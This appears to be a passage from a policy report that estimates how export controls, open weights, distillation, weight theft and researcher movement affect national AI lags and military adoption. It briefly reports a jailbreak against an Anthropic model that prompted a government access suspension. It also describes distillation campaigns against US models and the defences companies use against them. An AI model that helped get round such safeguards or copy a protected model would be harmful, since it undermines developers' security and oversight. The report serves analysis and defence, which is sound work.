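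IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* warned that sales at the limit would raise China's processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 baseline. For 890,000 chips, that implies a baseline of about 350,000 H100-equivalents, which can hardly be China's whole stock. The increase would be about a third of the 2.7 million H100-equivalents in the table.

Few of the chips seem to have arrived, so counting export licences would have badly overstated China's imports. Finance.ua's *Huawei готовится к доминированию на рынке ИИ-чипов Китая в 2026 году* reported in May that customs disputes and American conditions on use had blocked deliveries despite the licences. UDN, citing The Wall Street Journal, adds that Chinese officials privately told companies to stop buying Nvidia chips.

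### The remote-access rule of November 2026

As controls on chip shipments tightened, Chinese companies rented computing time abroad. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips, and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. BIS (2026) said the new rule was meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions in this way. BIS officially calls the chips "super intelligence" chips, but the label does not imply any level of ability.

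The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that the supplier knows is giving, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). Restricted companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. The rule also applies when a customer uses the data centre to train models for such a company. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) stresses that the rule is a licence requirement, not a ban.

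Suppliers must also get a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. The Commerce Secretary judged that these five countries had a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Recipients with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments each month.

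Private companies must do much of the checking. A chip seller has to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns each one. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt. The data centre needs its own licence if it starts serving restricted companies above the threshold, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that a data centre already serving them above that level has 90 days to get a licence. That period ends on 17 February 2027.

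TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 15,832. It takes 758 H100s to exceed 12 million, or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s. For 16-bit work, the threshold equals

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion FLOP a second, or 7.5 × 10^17

Suppose one company uses all of that for a single training run of 90 days, which is 7.8 million seconds, and achieves 40% of peak speed:

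7.5 × 10^17 × 7.8 million × 0.4 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

OpenAI has never published how much compute it used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, but the usual estimate is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The run uses roughly a tenth of that, and a year-long run would use almost half. Training with 8-bit numbers could double either figure, because chips do 8-bit operations twice as fast while their TPP stays the same.

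A country limited to a tenth of GPT-4's compute could still match GPT-4 as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given performance falls threefold a year, the slowest rate of improvement from better methods in the previous section, matching GPT-4 in late 2026 takes less than 4 × 10^23 FLOP. The threshold allows about six times that, but it still blocks a frontier run, which would need far more chips in one place.

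A company could also rent just under the limit from each of ten unconnected data centres. The rule adds together sites that share work over a network, so the sites would have to stay unconnected. That would make them poorly suited to training one large model, but they could still handle jobs that split easily, such as answering users' requests or generating training data. The rule also covers only foreign data centres, which leaves American ones as another gap.

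The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had long advised that its rules did not cover selling computing time, and had supported a bill that would give it power over such sales. The House of Representatives passed that bill in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already forbade some of this renting, but a court could disagree.

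### Turning lost compute into months

The waiting-time formula from the previous section gives a rough idea of what a control does to the lag. If a country's compute falls by a factor R, the delay is

t = ln(R) / ln(a × m)

where a is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency and m is the yearly growth of the country's own compute. The account above implies that China's stock grew about 1.5-fold in 2026. The table uses efficiency gains of six- and tenfold a year.

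| Change | R | Effect on the lag |
|---|---|---|
| China loses all its rented compute | 1.6 | 2 to 3 months longer |
| China gets the H200s allowed by the January rule | 1.33 | 1 to 2 months shorter |
| Whole gap between American and Chinese compute | 7.2 | 9 to 11 months in total |

The last row, a check on the method, predicts a lag somewhat longer than the roughly six months that most tests show, perhaps because Chinese developers also learn from American models and published research. The formula treats all compute as equally useful for training and assumes that no company depends on one source more than another. The concentration of compute also matters. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, so China's biggest single training run could be further behind than its total compute suggests.

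### Do controls slow China or speed up its substitutes?

Reports from late 2026 support the view that controls lengthen the lag. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Moonshot, which rents computing power to train its models and prefers overseas providers, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas access. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, could be delayed until around the middle of 2027. SBS's *미국 칩 규제 강화, 중국 AI모델 개발에 직격탄* reports that Moonshot has already dropped a $150 million rental deal in Indonesia. Moonshot's delay would be larger than the two or three months in the table, but the national lag depends on the best model from any Chinese company, and others rent less of their computing power.

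The delay at Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is weaker evidence. The company missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, but the new rule had barely taken effect by then, and The Business Times' source blamed the delay partly on American defences against distillation. The rule could still push the release into 2027. All these accounts come from anonymous insiders, and a company that is behind schedule has reason to blame the US government.

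The opposing argument is that controls create customers for Chinese chips. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model of April 2026 for Huawei's processors, and Chinese cloud companies then rushed to order them. Huawei expects AI chip revenue of $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion. Bernstein forecast that Huawei would take 55% to 60% of the Chinese market in 2026 without H200 sales and 45% to 48% with them, according to ServerNews' *Huawei сравняла долю с NVIDIA на китайском рынке ИИ-чипов*. The difference is a rough measure of the effect. Ten percentage points of that market is worth about $3 billion.

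Controls may also encourage developers to use computing power more efficiently. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links tighter controls to faster production of Chinese chips and wider use of efficient models. Z.ai claims that the design of its GLM-5.4 lets it match models three or four times its size. Controls also cost American firms sales. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* argues that the controls will cripple American makers of chipmaking equipment.

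The substitution argument accounts for demand better than supply, because extra orders cannot give Huawei memory that nobody in China can yet make in volume. In the short run, those orders mostly raise prices, which have gone up about 20% for the Ascend 950PR. DeepSeek's move is also narrower than it sounds, because Huawei confirmed in April only that its systems could run V4, and running a model is much easier to transfer than training one. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors that manufacturing capacity would be the main constraint on Chinese AI chips from 2026 to 2028. Beijing would probably be building a domestic industry even without export controls, since it discouraged purchases of the H200 when Washington offered them.

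Until about 2028, export controls probably lengthen China's lag more than substitution shortens it, though by months rather than years. After that, the balance is less clear. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but it expects Huawei's individual chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

### How long a control takes to show

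Controls on chip sales act slowly because chips already in a country keep working. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and reported training its underlying model on Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until the controls were tightened in October 2023. Because these chips predated the relevant control, R1's success did not prove that the controls had failed, as some observers believed it did. Controls on memory also take effect with a delay. BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024, but Huawei's stockpile lasted into 2026, and models trained on the smaller supply that follows will mostly appear in 2027 or later.

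Controls on chipmaking equipment take even longer to have an effect. The 2022 restrictions are a major reason SMIC cannot match the latest manufacturing processes, and Epoch AI expects the gap on paper between Huawei's and Nvidia's best chips to widen from about sevenfold in 2026 to 17.5-fold in 2027. Controls on renting computing power can work quickly because a data centre can end a contract at once. If BIS enforces the remote-access rule after February 2027, the effect should appear in Chinese model releases between spring and the end of that year.

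As a working rule, a planner can allow three to twelve months for a control on renting computing power to take effect, about two years for one on chips or memory, and five or more for one on equipment. An analyst who measures the lag in AI capabilities a year after a chip rule will usually find no change and conclude that the rule failed. If a delay appears after two years, the analyst may credit a more recent rule that was in the news instead. Small effects are easy to miss even at the right time, because a two-month delay is smaller than the disagreement between published estimates of China's lag.

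## Estimating what crosses borders through open models, copying, theft and people

Chinese developers have about a seventh of America's compute but trail by only about six months, partly because they don't have to rediscover everything the leaders know. Most other states have no frontier developer and depend almost entirely on what they can get from abroad. For each channel, a planner needs to know what it transfers, how quickly, what the recipient still has to supply, and whether a government can close it.

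### Published methods

Other developers can learn from a published method how to train or run a model with less compute. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes the design changes behind the company's July model. The company estimates that these changes, together with better training and data, get about 2.5 times as much out of each unit of compute as its previous generation did. It also gave away software for running one of the new components.

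The waiting-time formula gives a rough value for such a disclosure. If a follower's costs were already falling 8.4-fold a year, the middle rate used earlier, an immediate 2.5-fold saving would shorten its wait by

ln(2.5) / ln(8.4) = 0.43 years

or about five months. The real benefit is probably smaller. Moonshot measured the gain itself, and it has not released all of its training data or every part of its training process, as Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* points out. The follower also needs compute and engineers who can make the method work at scale.

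Governments can do little about a method once someone has published it. They could press companies to publish less, but the leading American companies already keep most of their methods secret for commercial reasons.

### What it takes to run a downloaded model

Open weights transfer a finished model quickly. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a paid service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. From then on, a state needed only the hardware and staff to run it.

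Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot stores most of them in a compressed format that takes about half a byte each, or 1.4 terabytes in total. The download is about 1.56 terabytes because it also includes the data needed to decode that format, and some parts are stored more precisely. That is roughly twice the memory Z.ai's GLM-5.4 needs at one byte per weight.

Kimi K3 is a "mixture of experts", a model that contains many specialised sub-networks and uses only a few at a time. It selects 16 of its 896 experts for each token, so only 104 billion weights take part in each step. This greatly reduces the computation but not the memory needed. *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (爱范儿, 2026) explains that all the experts have to stay loaded because the next token may need different ones.

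Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill just over 11 chips. A working system also needs memory for the text it is processing.

| Hardware | Total memory | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| 12 H200 chips | 1.7 terabytes | Holds the weights, with little room for anything else |
| 16 H200 chips in two servers | 2.3 terabytes | Runs the model slowly |
| 8 B300 chips in one server | 2.3 terabytes | Runs it faster, on chips that handle the compressed format directly |
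| 64 or more linked chips | Depends on the chip | Moonshot's recommendation for efficient use |

The second row uses measurements a user posted on Moonshot AI's page at Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The system produced 17 tokens a second for a single request and 147 in total for 54 simultaneous requests. This is one unofficial report, but it gives exact settings that others can check. *2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開 動かすには1億円超級サーバが必要?* (Raymond, 2026) estimates that 12 to 16 H200s would cost 100 to 200 million yen including servers, or very roughly a million dollars.

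In the example question, a state with about a million dollars of hardware could therefore attempt the 32-step simulated attack. Suppose, using an invented split, that the model generates 2 million of the 100 million tokens in an attempt and the rest are input. At 17 tokens a second, generating them takes about 33 hours. Ten attempts in a row would take about two weeks, and about one would succeed at the rate seen in the British and American tests.

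Running many attacks at once would take much more hardware. After loading the weights, the 16-chip system had room for about 309,000 tokens, enough for three attacks using 100,000 tokens each. Kimi K3 can in principle work with a million tokens at a time, but this system could not hold a single request of that length. A state that can run the model may therefore be unable to match a well-equipped laboratory's results with it.

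Export controls do little to prevent this use. Sixteen H200s have a total processing performance of about 253,000, or 2% of the threshold in the November remote-access rule. A restricted company could rent enough chips for 47 such systems at a single foreign data centre without exceeding the threshold. States that cannot legally import Nvidia chips would find it harder to own the hardware, but they would need to smuggle only 16 chips.

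Moonshot's licence is an even weaker barrier. Under its main restriction, quoted in Willison (2026), companies that sell access to models and have group revenue above $20 million over 12 months need a separate agreement before using Kimi K3 commercially. This doesn't cover a defence ministry running the model for itself, and Moonshot could do little if a government ignored the terms.

### Why other states depend on Chinese models

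China became a main source of open models because its companies kept releasing strong ones while the leading American companies kept their best weights private. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of Hugging Face downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American ones, according to Stanford researchers cited in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. The gap was wider among fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further for a particular purpose. In September 2025, 63% of new ones started from a Chinese model.

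More recent figures suggest a larger lead. *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026) cites Hugging Face figures of more than 3 billion downloads for Alibaba's Qwen models in six months, against 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. The article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Download counts are also a poor guide to government use, because automated systems can download the same model repeatedly and many downloads are of small models. Direct evidence of government use is better but rarer. For example, Thorbecke notes in *Why China can't quit 'open' AI* that Qwen models support the Singapore government's AI work.

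Giving models away won Chinese companies attention abroad and made it harder for American companies to charge high prices for similar systems, but free downloads did not bring in money for training. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* reported that Alibaba had launched Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only as hosted services, and that Z.ai was keeping GLM-5-Turbo closed. ChinaTalk attributes these decisions to a shortage of capital, and estimates that Gulf investors had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Z.ai, compared with about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI.

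The trend has had exceptions. In August, Alibaba said it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, then its strongest model (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers*). Moonshot had published Kimi K3 a week earlier. Companies may be deciding model by model, keeping some closed to earn money and opening others to attract users.

Beijing could also decide for them. Xi Jinping called for openness in AI in a July speech, which some observers took as a commitment to open weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi also called for security and control in that speech, and argues that the government has not yet settled how to balance them. That choice gets harder as open models become more useful for hacking. Companies face it too. Before its trouble with GLM-5.5, Z.ai delayed publishing the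 weights of GLM-5.3 because of the risk of cyberattacks.

No government can recall weights that people have already downloaded, but China could stop the next release. States that rely on Chinese models would keep the ones they have and could improve them with further training. Without such improvements, or comparable models from another developer, a lag of six months when releases stop would grow to 18 months a year later. A planner should forecast a halt separately from continued releases, because averaging the two gives a lag that neither case would produce.

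### Using a foreign company's service

A state that pays for a foreign AI service can use a leading model immediately and needs little hardware. But the supplier can end the service, and the supplier's government can force it to do so.

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to switch both models off for all customers to comply. Its other models stayed available. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

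The letter did not detail the security concern. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, already known software flaws, and it objected that other public models could find them too. This is Anthropic's account, and the government had described its evidence to the company only verbally.

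The restriction lasted 18 days. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter of 30 June in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence. The letter also covered "deemed exports", which are transfers of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Fortune (2026) reported Lutnick's statement that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. DW reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

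The order made no exception for allies, which is the important point for planners in allied countries. Eighteen days is only 5% of a year, but a government is most likely to cut off access during a dispute or a war, when the user may need the model most. A state that keeps a strong open-weight model on its own machines would fall back about six months (the open-model lag) instead of losing the capability altogether.

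A company can cut off all its customers more easily than it can block access from a single country. American companies already restrict access from China, but US agencies say Chinese developers have obtained it through intermediaries.

### Distillation

Those agencies were mainly concerned with distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects its answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This copies part of the stronger model's ability, but the developer still needs a reasonably good model to start from, compute for training and continued access to the stronger model.

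Distillation can work very well. For its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. One with 32 billion weights solved 72.6% of the problems from an American mathematics competition. The same starting model solved only 47% when DeepSeek trained it by large-scale reinforcement learning instead. The paper is less informative about whether a company can approach the frontier this way, because the smaller model learned from one about 20 times its size.

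On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that the companies have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and say it makes development "significantly shorter", but their executive summary gives no figure in months.

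The agencies also dispute the $5.6 million training cost that DeepSeek reported. They say it leaves out the true cost of data obtained through distillation, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). If they are right, a planner who relied on the $5.6 million figure would underestimate the cost for a state that has to train without access to a stronger model.

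American companies had made similar accusations earlier. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. DeepSeek has denied part of the general charge. During peer review of its R1 paper, published in *Nature* in 2025, the company said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its web data could contain text written by AI. Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute, because the American companies hold the access records and the Chinese companies hold the training data.

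The accusation about Kimi K3 is harder to reconcile with the dates. Digital Trends reported in July that White House officials had accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, and that Moonshot had not publicly responded. Anthropic released Fable 5 a few days before withdrawing it on 12 June, and restored it on 1 July. Kimi K3 went on sale on 16 July. So Moonshot could have had ordinary access for less than three weeks, which is enough to influence the last stage of training but probably not to account for most of the model's ability. It would have had much longer to learn from older Claude models.

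A rough calculation suggests that distillation might shorten China's lag by three to four months. The compute method in the previous section used a 7.2-fold gap between American and Chinese compute and 1.5-fold yearly growth in China's stock. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as estimated in a study that left out distilled models, the method predicts a lag of 11 months. If efficiency improves 16- to 20-fold a year, as estimated in a study that included them, the predicted lag is seven to seven and a half months.

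This is closer to an upper limit than a central estimate. The two efficiency studies used different models and tests, and the higher rate also includes improvements from later stages of training and from tuning models for benchmarks. A planner could assume that distillation shortens China's lag by zero to four months, in which case the lag would rise from about six months to between six and ten if American companies blocked all distillation.

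The volume of copied text does little to narrow the range. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on almost 15 trillion tokens, so a few billion tokens of copied answers would be a tiny share. But the R1 experiment shows that a small set of good answers can improve a model more than a great deal of other training. A better estimate would require comparing two versions of the same model, one trained with the copied answers and one without, and no company accused of copying has an incentive to publish that comparison.

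Hacking results are weak evidence about how much distillation contributes. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed by four months at hacking and six months overall, even though American companies block many hacking requests, which should make this skill harder to distill than others. The skill may come mostly from general programming ability, which is easier to copy, or Chinese developers may have built much of it themselves.

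The companies are mainly responsible for closing this channel. MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* reports that the agencies advise them to look for unusual use, share information and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. Such defences can make copying harder, but a company that sells answers to millions of people can't stop all of them from using the answers for training. The defences may have contributed to Z.ai's missed November release of GLM-5.5.

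### Theft of weights and secrets

Stolen weights give the thief a complete model, possibly one that the developer has never released. Weights the size of Kimi K3's take about 21 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, or two weeks if the owner limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second. To run the model, the thief then needs compatible software and the same kind of hardware that a state would need to run a downloaded open model.

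The research institute RAND set out five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each describes the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop:

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

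A planner can use the levels to estimate who might have a closed model. If its developer meets Level 3 but not Level 4, the forecast should allow for theft by any state with a leading hacking agency. RAND concluded that defending against the most capable states would take much more investment over several years, so an official who wants to prevent such theft has to start well before the models worth stealing exist.

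Theft matters most for unreleased models and soon after a release. If open-weight models trail by six months, a state that steals a newly released model gets it about six months before it could download an equivalent. Stealing an unreleased model gives the state a longer lead. The lead then shrinks unless the state can steal again or learn enough from the weights to improve its own models.

Prosecutions are a late and incomplete sign of theft. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had begun copying files in 2022, more than three and a half years before the verdict. The files described Google's AI chips and the systems that link them, not model weights. Designs like these save engineering work, but the recipient still has to make or buy the hardware.

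A state that steals model weights has good reason to hide them, so public tests may never reveal the theft. A three-year forecast should therefore include theft as a separate possibility. If a planner puts the chance at 10% a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one theft in three years is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%.

### Movement of researchers

Researchers who move abroad bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a large training run stable. This knowledge takes months or years to affect the new country's models, because the newcomers need colleagues, data and compute to apply it.

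MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, tracked authors at a leading AI conference. Among roughly the top fifth, the share working in the United States fell from 59% in 2019 to 42% in 2022, while the share working in China rose from 11% to 28%. The share with a first degree from a Chinese university rose from 29% to 47%. The figures are four years old and do not show how many people moved between the two countries. China's share could also have grown because more graduates stayed at home.

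DeepSeek's staff fit that second explanation. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) found that more than half of the company's researchers had never left China to study or work. Returning researchers are therefore one of several sources of expertise for China. They probably matter more to a smaller state, where a few experienced people could make up most of the team able to run a large model.

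A government can refuse visas or restrict which foreigners work on sensitive models. The June order briefly imposed a restriction of the second kind by cutting off Anthropic's foreign staff. But either measure can also send researchers to a rival, along with what they already know.

### The channels compared

| Channel | Speed | Completeness | Ease of closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Immediate to read, months to apply | Ideas, without the data or weights | Very hard after publication |
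| Open weights | Days, if the state already has the chips | The whole released model | Impossible for past releases; the developer's government can stop future ones |
| Foreign service | Immediate | Use of the model, within the supplier's limits | Easy for official customers; harder where intermediaries resell access |
| Distillation | Weeks to months | Part of the model's ability | Hard; companies can raise the cost |
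| Theft of weights | Minutes to weeks once a thief has access | The whole model, even if unreleased | Costly, and hardest against the most capable states |
| Theft of designs and other secrets | Months to years | Part of the engineering knowledge | Hard, especially against insiders |
| Movement of researchers | Months to years | Practical knowledge | Partly possible, but restrictions can drive people to rivals |

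## Judging whether a state can put AI to military and intelligence use

A state can download or steal a model in days, but its forces may need years to use it in operations. That delay can be much longer than the time by which the state's models trail the leading ones. A planner who ignores it will credit rivals with capabilities their forces cannot yet use.

### From a model to a fielded capability

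Suppose an intelligence service wants a model to read intercepted messages and draft reports. The messages sit in several databases, in formats from older software, and few analysts have permission to see all of them. The databases are on networks with no internet connection, so staff have to carry the model in, install chips to run it and repeat the work for every update. Engineers then connect it to the analysts' search tools and report templates. Testers need to know how often it mistranslates a dialect or invents a detail, and whether an enemy could fool it with planted messages. Analysts need training in when to distrust it, and commanders need doctrine, meaning rules for which decisions they can base on its reports.

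Putting AI in weapons is harder. For example, a model that steers a drone has to run on a small onboard chip and work with the drone's sensors and radio while an enemy jams the signal.

The United States had not finished this work by mid-2026, even though its companies lead in AI. President Trump's orders of 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), cover almost every step:

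| Step | What agencies must produce | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Faster buying of the best models, from several suppliers | 120 days |
| Secure computing | A plan for high-security data centres and an AI test range | 90 days |
| Data | Shared exchanges of data and models across separate networks | 120 days |
| Testing | Standard methods for testing and verifying AI | 120 days |
| Training | A curriculum for national security staff | 120 days |
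| Doctrine | An updated directive on autonomy in weapons | 90 days |

Even in the leading country, national security staff had less capable models than the public, a "capability gap" that the White House also wants to close.

A follower can therefore field a capability before the leader does. Suppose a follower gets an equivalent model six months late and needs 20 months to field it, while the leader needs 30. The follower fields it in month 26, four months before the leader. Something similar happened with the aircraft carrier, which Britain invented.

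### Three theories of who adopts

Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory explains the carrier case by how much money and organisational change an innovation requires. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, he measures the financial requirement by unit cost and by whether the technology has commercial uses or only military ones. The organisational requirement depends on whether a force has to redefine its main task or reduce the standing of an elite such as fighter pilots. An expensive innovation that requires little organisational change favours rich, established powers, while a cheap one that requires deep reorganisation gives newer forces a chance to overtake them.

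This implies that militaries will adopt AI faster for some uses than for others. Many forces will probably be quick to adopt software that labels objects in drone video, because it is fairly cheap and does not change the chain of command. Software that plans operations threatens the people who run the leading militaries, as do drone swarms that replace crewed aircraft. Horowitz notes that European armies all had railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time in the mid-19th century, but the Prussians were the first to combine them to move and concentrate forces quickly.

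The political scientist Jeffrey Ding puts more weight on skills. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe 2021) treats AI as a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere and has its full effect only after other technologies and organisations change around it. Factories made large gains from electricity when they gave each machine its own motor, but gained little from just replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. Electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s, some 50 years after the first industrial dynamo. The US Navy could have used radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board.

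Ding and Dafoe argue that such technologies favour militaries that can draw on a broad civilian base of engineers. Their main evidence is a comparison of Russia and Britain. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but at the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914 one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans obtained detailed Russian marching orders and captured 100,000 men. Russia's weak economy or conservative officers could also explain this, so Ding and Dafoe checked submarines, which need a narrower set of skills, and found a much smaller gap with Britain. The check helps, but they acknowledge that comparing only two countries limits how far the result applies.

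According to Ding and Dafoe's theory, a large supply of ordinary AI engineers matters more to a military than star researchers or the best model. They also expect the largest military effects to come late, possibly around the 2050s if AI follows electricity's timetable.

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue that advanced weapons have become much harder to copy. Imperial Germany matched the British battleship Dreadnought in about three years. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005, and China's J-20 followed in 2017 despite extensive spying. In an interview with Gady (2019), they explained that much of the necessary knowledge is tacit and spread among many engineers and workers who never write it all down. Parts that work separately can fail when combined, and a tiny flaw in a turbine blade can destroy an engine. They noted in The Washington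 Post that engineers on the earlier F-117 stealth aircraft estimated that the last 10% of the work accounted for 40% of the cost.

China had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines over a decade, but in 2019 its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests. It has since fitted its own engines to the J-20, so the difficulty only delayed China.

Model weights are an exception to this argument because a copied file works exactly like the original, but the argument does apply to the sensors, data links and aircraft around the model. It is also weaker for some weapons than for others. Robert Farley objected in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that many of the weapons governments worry about, such as cruise missiles, are considerably easier to master than a stealth fighter.

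The three theories disagree most about whether AI will narrow the gap between strong and weak militaries. Horowitz thinks it could, if commercial AI stays close to what armies need. Ding and Dafoe doubt it, partly because they set a higher bar for adoption. By their standard, an army that bought one dynamo had not electrified, and an army that uses a model to translate documents has not adopted AI, though it has by a looser one. The theories also imply different predictions for particular states. A rich Gulf state with few engineers should do well if money is the main obstacle, while India should do better if broad skills are. Gilli and Gilli would look instead for long experience in building complete weapon systems, which neither money nor a large software industry can quickly replace.

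### How long earlier weapons took to spread

Past weapons give a rough base rate for how long adoption usually takes. The table counts from when a weapon first entered service, except for nuclear weapons and armed drones, which it counts from first use in war. Later nuclear states count as adopters from their first test.

| Weapon | First user | First followers | Tenth state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought battleship | Britain, 1906 | Germany, 1909 (3 years) | 1914 (8 years) |
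| Aircraft carrier | Britain, 1918 | United States and Japan, 1922 (4 years) | About 1960 (42 years) |
| Nuclear weapons | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 (4 years) | North Korea, 2006 (61 years), counting South Africa, which gave its weapons up |
| Armed drones | United States, 2001 | Britain and Israel, by 2010 | Between 2011 and 2019 (10 to 18 years) |

The drone row relies on the University of Pennsylvania's *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, which counts three countries with armed drones before 2011 and 18 more by 2019.

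The time to the first follower barely distinguishes these technologies, because a strong industrial rival took three or four years to match a battleship, a carrier or an atomic bomb. The time to the tenth state varies far more and depends heavily on whether anyone is selling. Brazil received its first dreadnought from a British shipyard in January 1910, the same month the US Navy commissioned its own first. Most of the later carrier navies also started with British ships, but nobody openly sold nuclear weapons. Buying battleships did not give Brazil a reliable fleet, however. In November 1910 their crews mutinied over flogging and threatened to bombard Rio de Janeiro.

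Armed drones spread quickly once exporters were willing to supply them. The campaign group Drone Wars UK listed 26 countries that had large, reusable armed drones in its *Armed drones proliferation update* (2022) and 48 that operated them in its *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025). Of the 48, 23 had bought their first from Turkey. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, found that security threats such as terrorism were only one of the factors that drove states to acquire armed drones.

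Smaller drones spread even further. Vision of Humanity's *How drones have shaped the nature of conflict* reports that the number of states using drones rose from 16 to 40 between 2018 and 2023, and the number of non-state groups that had carried out a drone attack rose from 6 to 91.

Drones are the best comparison for states' use of AI models trained by others, because a few permissive suppliers can equip dozens of customers. If anything, downloaded weights should spread faster, since they need no factory or sales contract. Aircraft carriers and naval radio are better comparisons for AI in command and planning, because forces get the equipment long before they learn to use it. Japan commissioned its first carrier in 1922 and sent six together to attack Pearl Harbor 19 years later. Nuclear weapons are a good comparison only for training frontier models, which also requires a scarce input that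 a few governments can restrict.

The cases vary so much that an analyst can find a precedent for almost any answer. An analyst could alarm a minister by citing the eight years dreadnoughts took to spread, or reassure one by citing the 42 years carriers took. Scholars also disagree about how to classify the cases. Farley objected that Dreadnought was easy to copy because, unlike stealth, it mostly rearranged existing technology. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Gilli and Gilli replied that some of Dreadnought's components were very new, and that the F-22 also improved on existing ones. Both descriptions are defensible, so classing a weapon as new or as a rearrangement of existing technology can't settle which cases belong together.

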